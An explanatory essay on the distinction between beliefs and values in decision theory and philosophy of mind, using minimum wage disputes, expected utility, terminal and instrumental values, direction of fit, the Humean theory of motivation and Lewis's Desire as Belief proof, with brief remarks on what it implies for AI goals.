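# Beliefs and Values in Rational Agents, and What the Distinction Means for AI Goals

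## What are beliefs and values, and how do they combine in a decision?

Philosophers of mind and decision theorists commonly divide an agent's mind into beliefs and values. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a machine. A belief represents how things are, and it is mistaken if they are otherwise. A value is something the agent wants. The broader term is desire, a state that disposes an agent to bring something about. Explaining an action usually requires both a belief and a value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she will be at a party. Anyone who knows both things predicts that Jay will stay at home. If Jay had not heard the news, or did not mind meeting Sally, there would be no basis for the prediction.

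### Two disagreements about a minimum wage

Suppose Ruth supports a rise in the US federal minimum wage and Daniel opposes it. Both want low-paid workers to be better off. Ruth expects employers to absorb most of the cost, while Daniel expects them to cut jobs. This is a disagreement in belief, and studies of employment after earlier increases are evidence about who is right. If the jobs do disappear, Ruth was wrong, and she herself would accept that as a reason to change her mind about the policy.

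Suppose instead that they both accept the US Congressional Budget Office's forecast in *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), that the proposed increase would leave 0.7 million more people without work and 0.4 million fewer people in poverty. Ruth thinks the reduction in poverty is worth the lost jobs, but Daniel thinks it is wrong to put some people out of work so that others can earn more. A better forecast might change the figures, but once they agree on the figures, more data about jobs and poverty will not show that either is mistaken. They differ in how much they want one result compared with the other, which is a difference in value.

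Evidence can still change Daniel's view if that view depends on another belief. Perhaps he minds job losses so much because he thinks that people who lose work young rarely recover, and researchers can check that claim. The only part of his view that evidence can't test is what he wants for its own sake.

Real arguments tend to mix beliefs and values. In 2019, the CBO's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* forecast that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.3 million jobs. In response, the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers will see huge gains from minimum wage hike, CBO finds* first gave reasons to doubt the number, then argued that even if it were right, an overwhelming share of low-wage workers would gain. A reader could reject the first argument and still accept the second. Some disagreements are almost entirely about values. According to a post on the economics site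 Econlib, American and British writers who argued over minimum wages in the early twentieth century agreed that a legal minimum would cause unemployment but disagreed about whether that unemployment would be good for society.

In 1953, the economist Milton Friedman judged that most policy disputes were about beliefs rather than values, and that progress in economics could in principle settle them. The economist Richard McKenzie, who opposes minimum wages, concedes in the Cato Institute's *Was Friedman Wrong about Minimum Wage* that the minimum wage dispute continues more than seventy years and hundreds of studies later. Persistence alone does not prove that the dispute is about values, since each side has its own studies to cite.

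A survey of 65 labour economists at leading US universities gives more direct evidence. In *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) asked them how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, and where they stood on issues such as redistribution and the balance between equity and efficiency. The answers about values accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in support for a higher minimum wage. The job-loss estimates alone accounted for 2.5 per cent, and adding them to the values did not improve the prediction. Beliefs mattered more on some other questions. For example, economists' estimates of how much of the pay gap between men and women came from discrimination explained about a fifth of the variation in their views on affirmative action.

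Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that answers about values may partly reflect beliefs. An economist who believes that redistribution is very costly might, for that reason, report caring little about equity. The researchers were not persuaded that this explained their results, but they found it hard to devise a test that would rule it out. The survey is good evidence that job-loss estimates did not drive opinion, but weaker evidence that values free of any belief did.

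In an experiment reported in *Political Commitment, Policy Consequences, and Moral Beliefs*, Agarwal and Fairris (2022) gave 2,242 US respondents randomly chosen estimates of a minimum wage's effects, with employment losses ranging from 1 to 20 per cent. The estimates changed people's support somewhat, but rarely fundamentally. Support tended to change least among respondents with strong moral views about the policy that did not depend on its consequences.

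### Credence, utility and expected utility

Ruth need not be certain about jobs, because beliefs come in degrees. Decision theorists write a degree of belief, or credence, as a probability between 0 and 1. The CBO's 2019 forecast, for example, gave a central figure of 1.3 million lost jobs and about a two-thirds chance that the loss would fall between roughly zero and 3.7 million. Someone who adopts the forecast has a credence of about 0.67 that the loss will fall in that range.

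Wants come in degrees too. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Utility in this sense measures preference and need not track pleasure or self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that a utility function can represent a person's preference for dying over letting their child die as easily as a taste for lavish dinners.

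Researchers can sometimes estimate such trade-offs by specifying the facts for respondents. In the choice experiment *Minimum wages, morality, and efficiency* (2019), respondents read what unemployment would be with and without a minimum wage and then voted. The average respondent would give up the minimum wage only if unemployment fell by at least 4.65 percentage points. Because respondents were told the employment outcomes, this figure is closer to a measure of their values than an ordinary poll result is, although they may have relied on their own beliefs about unstated effects, such as those on pay.

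Expected utility combines the two kinds of number. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o|a) × U(o)

where P(o|a) is the agent's credence that *o* will happen if the agent does *a*, U(o) is the utility of *o*, and Σₒ means "add up over all the outcomes". The result is an average of the utilities in which likelier outcomes count for more. Expected utility theory recommends the action for which this average is highest. (Decision theorists disagree about how to read the "if" when an action is a sign of something it does not cause, but everyday cases rarely turn on this.)

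The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the case of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The walker's credence in rain is 0.6, and the utilities are these:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

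Suppose the sky clears and the walker's credence in rain drops to 0.4. Taking the umbrella is still worth 5, but leaving it is now worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. The walker therefore leaves it at home, even though their values have not changed.

Now suppose the credence in rain is 0.6 again, but the utilities change to 2 for getting wet, 4 for being dry but encumbered, and 8 for being dry and free. Taking the umbrella is worth 4, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The walker again leaves it at home, this time with no change in the credence in rain. A neighbour who sees the walker set out without it cannot tell from that alone whether the credence or the utilities changed, and some theorists doubt that even a complete record of the walker's preferences would settle such questions.

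The second set of utilities ranks the three outcomes in the same order as the first but spaces them differently. Under the first set, being encumbered is halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the walker will leave the umbrella only if the chance of a dry day is above one half. Under the second, it is a third of the way up, so a chance above one third is enough. The actual chance is 0.4, so the walker takes the umbrella under the first set and leaves it under the second. Only the relative spacing matters, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the decision.

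The theory places few limits on what people may want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a minimal account of rationality, which addresses whether an agent's attitudes cohere but not which desires are appropriate. A walker who loved getting soaked would put different numbers in the table, get a different answer from the formula, and be no less rational for acting on it.

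### Terminal and instrumental values

The walker in the example wants to be dry (or wants whatever being dry is good for), and wants the umbrella only because of a belief about rain. A terminal value, or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something an agent wants only because the agent believes it leads to something else the agent wants.

English blurs the difference, because "want" covers both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, tried to sharpen it with an example in which someone's sister has pneumonia. That person wants to save the sister's life and wants to give her penicillin, and the two sentences look alike. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, therefore describes the decision as a programmer might, with four ingredients of different types:

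- the outcomes: the sister lives, or she dies;
- the actions: give penicillin, or withhold it;
- a utility function, which assigns utilities to outcomes: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function, which assigns each action a probability for every outcome: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it 0.3.

The expected utilities are 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it.

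A "type" in programming is a kind of data, and a strict language does not allow one type to be used where the program requires another. Utility and expected utility are like different types, because utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility belongs to actions. Both are numbers, but they measure different things, as wind speed and temperature do. Yudkowsky uses this distinction against a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son is really after her own happiness. When asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must still have valued that choice above the others. But the original claim was about which outcomes she wants, her own pleasant states of mind, while the reply is about the expected utility of an action. In this model every agent picks the action with the highest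 expected utility, whatever it cares about, so the reply doesn't show whether she was selfish.

The utility function includes terminal values but not instrumental ones. Penicillin, for example, has no utility of its own. Instrumental values appear once someone fills in the steps between action and outcome. If the drug clears the infection, and clearing the infection reliably saves the patient, a planner can aim at clearing the infection and work out the rest from there. Yudkowsky regards this as a computational shortcut, to be dropped wherever the link fails. Someone who needs to get into a car to buy chocolate does not rip the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would also get them in. Instrumental values also add nothing to total utility, and a definition on Arbital, an online reference site, warns that summing them risks counting the same good twice.

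An agent computes an instrumental value from a belief and a terminal value, so the instrumental value can change when only the belief does. Giving the sister penicillin is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 more than withholding it. If her relative came to believe that the drug makes pneumonia worse, with the two probabilities swapped, giving it would be worth 0.6 less than withholding it. The relative would then fight to keep it from her, even though the utilities would still be 1 and 0. A stranger who did not care whether she lived would assign both outcomes the same utility, so penicillin would have no instrumental value for the stranger under either belief.

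A terminal value can be outweighed by an action's other consequences and still be terminal. The relative would not save the sister if her recovery somehow led to the destruction of the Earth, but that does not make her life only a means to something else. Yudkowsky explains that an outcome, in this simple model, includes everything that follows from the action, so "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with a very low utility.

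Supporting or opposing the minimum wage is instrumental for both Ruth and Daniel. They differ in their conditional probabilities in the first version of their quarrel and in their utilities in the second. Real people are harder to sort this way, because a stated goal is often a means to something else. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who wants to ban guns in order to reduce crime. Reducing crime is itself a means for most people, who want it for the sake of the lives and happiness it protects. He doubts that people keep a record of how they came to value what they do. If he is right, they can't reliably tell which of their values depend on a belief.

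In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which is roughly the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing ways to reach a goal. AI researchers came to care about the distinction between beliefs and values because of this thesis. If it is true, a system that learns more should correct its beliefs and the instrumental values that rest on them, but learning need not bring its final goals any closer to human ones.

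## What makes a mental state a belief rather than a desire?

A belief and a desire can be about the same thing. Ruth may believe that the minimum wage will rise and also want it to rise. Philosophers say that the two states share a content, often written *p*, which here is the proposition that the minimum wage will rise. Since the content is the same, the difference between the belief and the desire must lie in how each state relates to the world or to the rest of what Ruth thinks and does.

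### The shopping list

Most discussions start from a story in Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), which Frost (2012) quotes at length in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up the same. But suppose butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it.

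Later philosophers applied the story to mental states and called the contrast "direction of fit". A belief is like the detective's record because it should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire is like the shopper's list because the world should change to match it. According to the reference article *Direction of Fit*, some philosophers hope to use the contrast to support the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that belief alone never moves anyone to act.

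Anscombe's own example concerned only orders and intentions, and Frost objects that her successors brought in desires, which behave differently. A man who intends to buy butter but picks up margarine has made a mistake, whereas nobody has made one if he simply wanted sunshine and it rained. It is also unclear in what sense the world "should" change to fit a desire. Frost points out that there is no moral sense in which it should change to fit someone's desire to commit murder out of curiosity.

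### How beliefs and desires react to contrary evidence

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), offered a version of the distinction that doesn't rely on "should". A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that *p* is false, whereas a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes the person to bring *p* about. Someone who believes that a road is dry will usually stop believing it after seeing water on it. Someone who wants the road dry, perhaps to paint lines on it, will still want that after seeing the water and may sweep it off.

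Smith's use of the word "perception" creates a problem. If perceiving that the road is wet includes believing that it is wet, then Smith has explained belief in terms of belief, as Sobel and Copp (2001) point out in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. If it means only that the road looks wet, the tendency is often missing. Drivers on hot days see what look like puddles ahead, and an experienced driver is not even slightly inclined to think that the road is wet. Counting a perception only when the driver takes it as evidence would make the explanation circular again, because taking something as evidence is itself a belief.

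Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, considers a defence of Smith on which a belief can tend to give way to a contrary appearance even when something stops it from doing so, just as sugar tends to dissolve in water but will not dissolve in water that is already saturated. Law doubts that this helps. Suppose a teacher draws two equal lines on a board, measures them, and adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal, but the teacher still believes they are equal, and Law sees no reason to think this belief has any tendency to give way. Smith's defender could answer that the measurement is holding the belief in place, since most people who had not measured the lines would trust their eyes. That seems right, but it means that a belief's reaction to an appearance depends on the person's other beliefs, so the test is no use to someone who does not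 yet know which of the person's states are beliefs.

Some desires also fail the test. Sobel and Copp describe Sue, who supports the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, but stops caring when they start losing. Her wish for them to win was surely a desire while it lasted. Law adds a finding by the economist Amartya Sen that Indian women rated their health as better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Law takes this as a case of people ceasing to want care that they know they won't get. The ratings are weaker evidence than Sue's case, since a woman who calls her health good may just be comparing herself with her neighbours, in which case her rating reflects what she believes rather than what she wants. Still, people often stop wanting what they cannot have, so persistence can't be what makes a state a desire.

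### Two attempted repairs

Lloyd Humberstone (1992) looked for the difference in people's attitudes to their own attitudes. As Frost explains the proposal, believing *p* partly consists in intending not to believe it if it is false. Wanting *p* partly consists in intending that *p* come about, given that one wants it. With B for believing, W for wanting and ¬ for "not", and with the condition written after the stroke:

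- belief: Intend(¬B*p* / ¬*p*)
- desire: Intend(*p* / W*p*)

Illusions are no longer a problem, because the teacher at the board can intend not to believe falsehoods without taking every appearance at face value. But a person who is ashamed of a craving may have no intention of satisfying it, and the craving is still a desire. Humberstone accepted that "intend" was too strong a word for such cases, and Frost complains that he never supplied a better one. Frost also finds the account circular, because an intention is itself a state that the world has to fit. The account also seems too demanding for simple minds, since it would require a dog that believes its bowl is full to have an intention about its own beliefs.

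Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, deliberately returns to defining belief and desire in terms of norms. On this account, a person has reason to change a belief when it does not match the world, while a desire gives the person a reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition, on which an unsatisfied desire gives its owner "a subjective reason" to satisfy it. Such a reason holds, roughly, from the person's own point of view, whether or not acting on it would be a good idea, which makes the murder example easier to accept. Stubborn believers and fickle fans are no longer counterexamples either. Sobel and Copp imagine Fred, who remains sure that it won't rain as black clouds approach. Fred has good reason to give up his view, and for Gregory that is enough to make it a belief,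 even if he never does.

Sobel and Copp had already raised a difficulty for accounts of this kind when discussing an earlier one by Nick Zangwill. They think the norms of evidence apply to a state because it is a belief, and not the other way round. They compare this to murder, which is wrong because of non-moral facts that set it apart from other killings. Similarly, some non-normative fact about beliefs should explain why the norms of evidence apply to them. A supporter of Gregory can reply that being a belief just consists in being subject to the norm, as being a bishop in chess consists in being subject to certain rules. But then we must settle whether anything gives an animal or a machine reasons before we can know whether it has desires, and that question is at least as hard.

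Frost concludes that philosophers should drop direction of fit altogether. The phrase suggests one relation between mind and world that can run either way, and Frost argues there is no such relation. A false belief has something wrong with it, but an unsatisfied desire need not.

### Truth and action as alternative tests

The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the phrase "belief aims at truth" in 1973, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*. Believing that snow is black is defective in a way that imagining it is not. Some philosophers take the aim literally, as a purpose of the believer or a function of the processes that form beliefs, while others take it as a rule to believe only what is true.

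Belief's aim at truth distinguishes it from similar states such as supposing and assuming, though it does not explain what a desire is. A person who supposes for the sake of argument that snow is black treats the idea as true for the moment, so on some accounts supposing has the same direction of fit as believing. But people can suppose whatever they like, whereas believing something at will is difficult or impossible. Similarly, it is acceptable to say "I assume that it is raining, but it is not raining", but very odd to say "I believe that it is raining, but it is not raining".

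Another approach defines belief and desire together, by how they combine to produce action. In a version associated with Robert Stalnaker, to believe *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if *p* were true. To desire *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring *p* about if one's beliefs were true. Because each definition refers to the other state, an observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together.

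This is still too simple to be a complete definition. A barrister may act throughout a trial as if her client were innocent without believing it. Some desires have no role in action at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) includes wishing never to have been born among the states that people group together as desires, and nobody can act to bring that about. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, therefore use a longer list of them. For example, a belief typically comes from perception, testimony or inference, and it combines with other beliefs to produce new ones. Sobel and Copp think an account like this might succeed where direction of fit does not.

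### When people say one thing and do another

A long list of roles creates a problem, because a state may play some of them but not others. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he must take another route, but he still drives towards the bridge on each of the next two days. In another case, Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet a good essay from a black student surprises her more than one from a white student, and this bias affects her grading.

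What Ben would say suggests that he believes the bridge is closed, but where he drives suggests that he doesn't. Philosophers have defended both views of such cases, and others hold that the person switches between two beliefs or has both at once. Tamar Gendler holds that the person believes what they sincerely judge to be true. She reserves "belief" for states that respond to evidence and argument, and calls the automatic response an "alief". Schwitzgebel replies that the ways people criticise one another do not fit this division neatly. Ben can fairly reproach himself for thinking that the bridge was still open, and a well-timed argument might sometimes interrupt Juliet's reaction. Schwitzgebel therefore regards both of them as in between believing and not believing, just as a man of five feet eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. An accurate description has to specify what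 they say, feel and do in different circumstances.

Such cases also challenge the idea that a person has one credence in each proposition. At his desk, Ben would give the bridge almost no chance of being open, but on the road he drives as though he were sure it is. A credence of 0.5 would not describe him either, because he does not act unsure. He doesn't, for instance, check the news or leave home early in case he has to turn back.

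Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that the facts don't fully settle what to call a belief. He recommends a definition on which someone fully believes a claim only if they act on it as well as sincerely agree with it, partly because this directs attention to how people live. That is a good reason to study conduct, but less clearly a reason to include it in the definition of belief, since a psychologist could study the same conduct using Gendler's terms "alief" and "belief".

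Nor can actions settle the matter alone. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Kaipeng, has come to accept the Stoic view that death is not bad, and he still trembles on the battlefield. Schwitzgebel treats this as another in-between belief. But perhaps Kaipeng believes the doctrine completely and simply has a strong desire to stay alive. A soldier who thinks that death is bad and a soldier who just doesn't want to die will tremble in much the same way. (Language models raise a similar problem, since they make assertions as well as act.)

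### Single states that do both jobs

Smith thought it incoherent for one state to have both directions of fit, but Frost finds a gap in the argument. In Smith's account, a belief gives way to contrary perceptions, while a desire persists through them and also moves the person to act. No state can both give way and persist, but Smith's definitions allow a state that gives way to contrary perceptions and also moves the person to act. Philosophers call such a state a "besire".

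Law argues that the normative version also allows a single state to be both a belief and a desire. Suppose someone offers you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it. The evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief, and the money gives you a reason to keep it. The example shows that two kinds of norm can apply to one state, but not that the state is both a belief and a desire, because believing in the pixies does not involve wanting them there.

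Ruth Millikan (1995) found better examples in animal signals, which she called "pushmi-pullyu" representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call both indicates that food is present and directs her chicks to come and eat it. The chicks do not need to form a belief about food and then combine it with a desire to eat. In Millikan's view, such representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal has separate beliefs only if it can represent a fact without committing to a particular use of it, and can later combine that fact with one goal or another. *Against representations with two directions of fit* (2014) rejects the idea that anything could have both directions of fit. A critic could describe the hen's call as two messages in one sound. But if a single state in the chick's brain leads straight from the sound to the approach, the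 two messages are only a way of describing that state.

A weight on a spring is an even simpler case. If *x* is the weight's position, *x*₀ its resting position and *k* the stiffness of the spring, the force on the weight is

F = −*k*(*x* − *x*₀)

The force depends on how far the weight has moved, so it carries information about the displacement, and it also pushes the weight back. We could describe the system as "believing" that the weight is 2 centimetres too far to the right or as "wanting" it 2 centimetres further to the left, and both would describe the same fact. The force depends only on the gap between the weight's position and its resting position, so it is the same when the weight is at 5 and its resting position is 3 as when the weight is at 2 and its resting position is 0.

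A thermostat that stores only the difference between the actual and the target temperature would be like the spring. One that stores the two temperatures separately is a little closer to having a belief and a desire, because each can change without the other. Turning the dial changes only the target, and holding a warm hand to the sensor changes only the reading. Few people would call the reading a belief, since the thermostat can use it only to switch the heating on and off. A creature that could use the same reading to decide whether to open a window or put on a coat would have a better claim to having a belief.

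### Wanting something and valuing it

When people say that they value something, they often mean more than that they are disposed to bring it about. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants to take a drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the desire to abstain to prevail. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts this person with a "wanton" addict, who has the same conflicting desires but no preference about which prevails.

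Gary Watson objected that a desire about one's desires is just another desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. He connected valuing with judging something good. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket, but sees nothing good in doing so. A person can also value something without wanting it. In his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Smith quotes Michael Stocker on depressed people who see all the good they could do but lack the will to do any of it.

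Philosophers disagree about whether valuing is closer to believing or to desiring. Watson thinks it is close to a belief because it is a judgement about what is good. David Lewis took it to be a kind of desire, the desire to desire something. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009, a reprint) defines a value as whatever "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". Other philosophers think that every desire includes a favourable evaluation. *Introduction* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) illustrates the dispute with Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across but sees no good in doing so. He wants the radios on if desires are just motivations, but not if desires are evaluations.

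When writers on AI discuss goals and values, they usually mean what motivates a system. Neither Bostrom's "final goal" nor Yudkowsky's "terminal value" requires the system to approve of the outcome it pursues or to judge it good. In this usage, a robot that, like Quinn's man, turned on radios for no further purpose would have radios being on as a terminal value, even if it sincerely described the activity as worthless.

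## Can a belief about what is good motivate action by itself?

Suppose Daniel, who opposes a higher minimum wage, becomes convinced that raising it would be good. Most people would expect him to start wanting it raised. According to the Humean theory of motivation, belief alone never moves anyone to act. On this theory, Daniel could come to want the increase, but only if he also has a desire that his new belief serves, perhaps a general desire to see good done. Opponents of the theory think that some beliefs about what is good or right can motivate action without such a desire.

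### Hume's claim and Smith's argument

The theory is named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he divides reasoning into two kinds and argues that neither can move anyone to act. A merchant does the arithmetic on his accounts because he wants to know what he must pay. We learn what leads to what by reasoning about causes, but the link can't matter to us if we care about neither the cause nor the effect. Reason could hold back a passion only by producing an opposing impulse, and Hume thinks it can't produce one by itself. He concludes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

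On this view, a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, and even then only in a loose sense. Someone who wants a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop wanting it once they learn that it isn't. If a desire involves no such mistake, it is not contrary to reason, even if it is a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger.

People often act without feeling much, which looks like a problem for Hume. He answers that some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. He may be right, but this answer makes his theory hard to test, since a Humean can attribute any action to a desire that nobody has noticed.

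Hume also argues that a passion represents nothing, and so cannot conflict with the truth. He writes that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to something else than his height does. This is hard to accept, because people are usually angry at someone or about something, and Ruth's wish for a higher minimum wage is plainly about the minimum wage. Modern Humeans tend to rely on a different argument, which Michael Smith published in 1987.

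Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, limits the theory to what he calls motivating reasons. The lecture notes *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Holton, 2009) illustrate the term with someone standing on another person's foot. The other person's pain is a normative reason to step off, meaning that it counts in favour of doing so. If the person stays there because they want to hurt the other and believe that staying does so, that desire and belief are their motivating reason. Smith claims that every motivating reason includes both a desire and a belief. He argues that to have such a reason is to have a goal, and that to have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit. On the usual account of direction of fit, such a state is a desire.

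The last step is the doubtful one. Hopes and wishes are also states that the world is supposed to fit, and Smith accepts the wider term "pro-attitude" for all such states. But as Holton points out, if a desire is just whatever gets a person to act, the theory is true by definition. If a desire is something more specific, Smith has to show that every action involves one. Holton suggests that intentions might be an exception, since people can control what they intend in a way they cannot control what they want.

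Even if every action requires a desire, a belief might be able to create that desire. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, gives the example of someone who believes they have a moral obligation to donate $200 to Oxfam. According to some rationalists, this belief can produce a desire to donate without the help of an existing desire to do whatever morality requires. These rationalists can accept Smith's whole argument and still reject Hume's claim that reason only serves the passions.

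### Moral beliefs that seem to move people

The everyday evidence for the anti-Humean side is that motivation tends to follow moral judgement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, a woman who thinks it right to keep a promise rather than help a stranger in need feels moved to keep it. If she comes to think that helping the stranger matters more, she will ordinarily feel moved to do that instead. This fits moral internalism, the view that anyone who truly grasps what is right is thereby motivated to do it. A Humean can explain the example equally well by saying that she wanted all along to do whatever was right and changed only her belief about what that was, just as the walker leaves the umbrella behind when the sky clears.

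Some anti-Humeans hold that a moral judgement is a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire. Smith objects that no state can have both directions of fit. In Holton's view, this objection confuses the content of the belief with the content of the desire. A person who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. One state could therefore be correct or incorrect depending on whether racism is wrong, and also dispose the person to reduce racism. Holton thinks Smith is left with an argument from economy, that there is no need to add a third kind of state because separate beliefs and desires already explain what people do.

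Stocker's cases of depression give Humeans a better argument. If a judgement about what is good can remain after the motivation is gone, the two are probably separate states. A defender of besires could answer that the depressed person now has an ordinary belief in place of the besire. But the defender would need evidence of this change other than the missing motivation, or the answer would only redescribe the case.

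In his 1988 paper *Desire as belief* (reprinted 1999), David Lewis has an imaginary anti-Humean give a more elaborate case. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend of yours, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good all things considered, so a belief seems to have overridden your desires. Lewis replies that your wish to hire the best philosopher is also a desire, but a "cold" one, while your wish to have Neiss as a colleague is "warm". This reply is close to Hume's point about calm passions and is equally hard to test.

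### Lewis's proof

Lewis did not leave the matter there. He tried to prove that a rational agent's desires cannot simply match the agent's beliefs about what is good. His target was a thesis that he called Desire as Belief:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Here V(A) is the desirability of A for the agent, and P(A is good) is the agent's credence that A would be good. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that hiring Meane would be good should, on this thesis, desire it to degree 0.7. The number V comes from the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, which assigns a desirability to every proposition. If E₁, E₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one is true, then

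V(A) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ|A) × V(A and Eᵢ)

This is the expected utility formula again, with any proposition A in place of an action. The scale has to run from 0 to 1 because credences do.

Lewis's first proof used rather heavy algebra. He gave a simpler one in 1996, in *Desire as belief II*, and most of the later discussion concerns that version. It has four steps:

1. The thesis must hold for a rational agent both before and after learning something. If the agent learns that A is true, the new desirability of A must therefore equal P(A is good | A), the credence that A is good given A.
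2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Philosophers call this assumption invariance.
3. It follows that P(A is good | A) = P(A is good). In other words, A and "A is good" must be probabilistically independent.
4. An agent who starts with independent credences can lose the independence through ordinary learning.

Lewis's reason for the second step is that V(A) is an average over the cases where A is true. Learning A rules out only the other cases, so the average should stay the same, as long as each remaining case keeps its value.

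For the fourth step, suppose a voter in the department gives a credence of 0.5 to Meane's being hired and 0.5 to its being good if Meane is hired, and treats the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a credence of 1/4. A trustworthy colleague who knows the truth about both tells the voter only that Meane will be hired or that it would be good if Meane were. This rules out one combination, and by the standard Bayesian rule for updating, the other three go up to 1/3 each:

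| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Hired, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The voter's credence that hiring Meane would be good is now 2/3. But hiring Meane is good in only one of the two remaining cases in which Meane is hired, so the voter's credence that it is good, given that Meane is hired, is still 1/2. According to Desire as Belief, the voter should want Meane hired to degree 2/3 now, and to degree 1/2 on learning that Meane will be hired. Invariance requires the two degrees to be the same.

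The extra credence comes entirely from the case where Meane is not hired. That case counts towards P(A is good) but not towards V(A), which averages only over cases where A is true.

Saying that desire only approximately matches belief doesn't help either. Suppose the voter starts with credence *a* that Meane will be hired and credence *g* that hiring Meane would be good. The colleague's statement raises the second credence from *g* to *g*/(*a* + *g* − *ag*), but the credence that hiring Meane would be good given that Meane is hired stays at *g*. If *a* and *g* are both 0.1, the results are about 0.53 and 0.1. Other evidence can also produce a gap. If the colleague had instead said that the two propositions were not both true, the figures in the original example would have been 1/3 and 0. Hájek and Pettit (2004) conclude in *Desire Beyond Belief* that even a rule of near-equality or proportionality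 would fail. Lewis gave up Desire as Belief rather than Bayesian updating.

### Could "good" change its meaning as the agent learns?

The proof assumes that "it would be good if Meane were hired" is the same proposition before and after the colleague speaks. Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but reject this assumption on behalf of the anti-Humean. Perhaps "good" is indexical, like "I" or "here", so that what it refers to depends on the speaker and the speaker's state of mind. On the simplest such theory, "A is good" means "I approve of A". When the voter's credences change, the voter's attitudes may change too, and the sentence may then express a new proposition, whose credence still matches V(A), while the figure of 2/3 is the credence of the old proposition.

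Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new proposition for every state of mind, there will almost always be one whose credence happens to equal V(A), but that gives us no reason to read it as a claim about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that some established ethical theories do give us a reason. Their best example concerns "right" rather than "good". Many consequentialists hold that the right action is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own credences. Suppose the woman whose sister has pneumonia thinks that penicillin will probably cure her sister. Giving it is then the right thing to do, but if her credences changed enough, withholding it would be right, even if what counts as a good result stayed the same.

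An indexical reading makes disagreement puzzling. If I say that A is good and you say it isn't, we are only reporting different attitudes, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that we still have something to discuss if we assume our minds work alike, because a difference in attitude is then a sign that one of us has gone wrong. This is persuasive for two doctors who disagree about penicillin, since one of them probably lacks information, but less so for Ruth and Daniel once they agree on all the forecasts.

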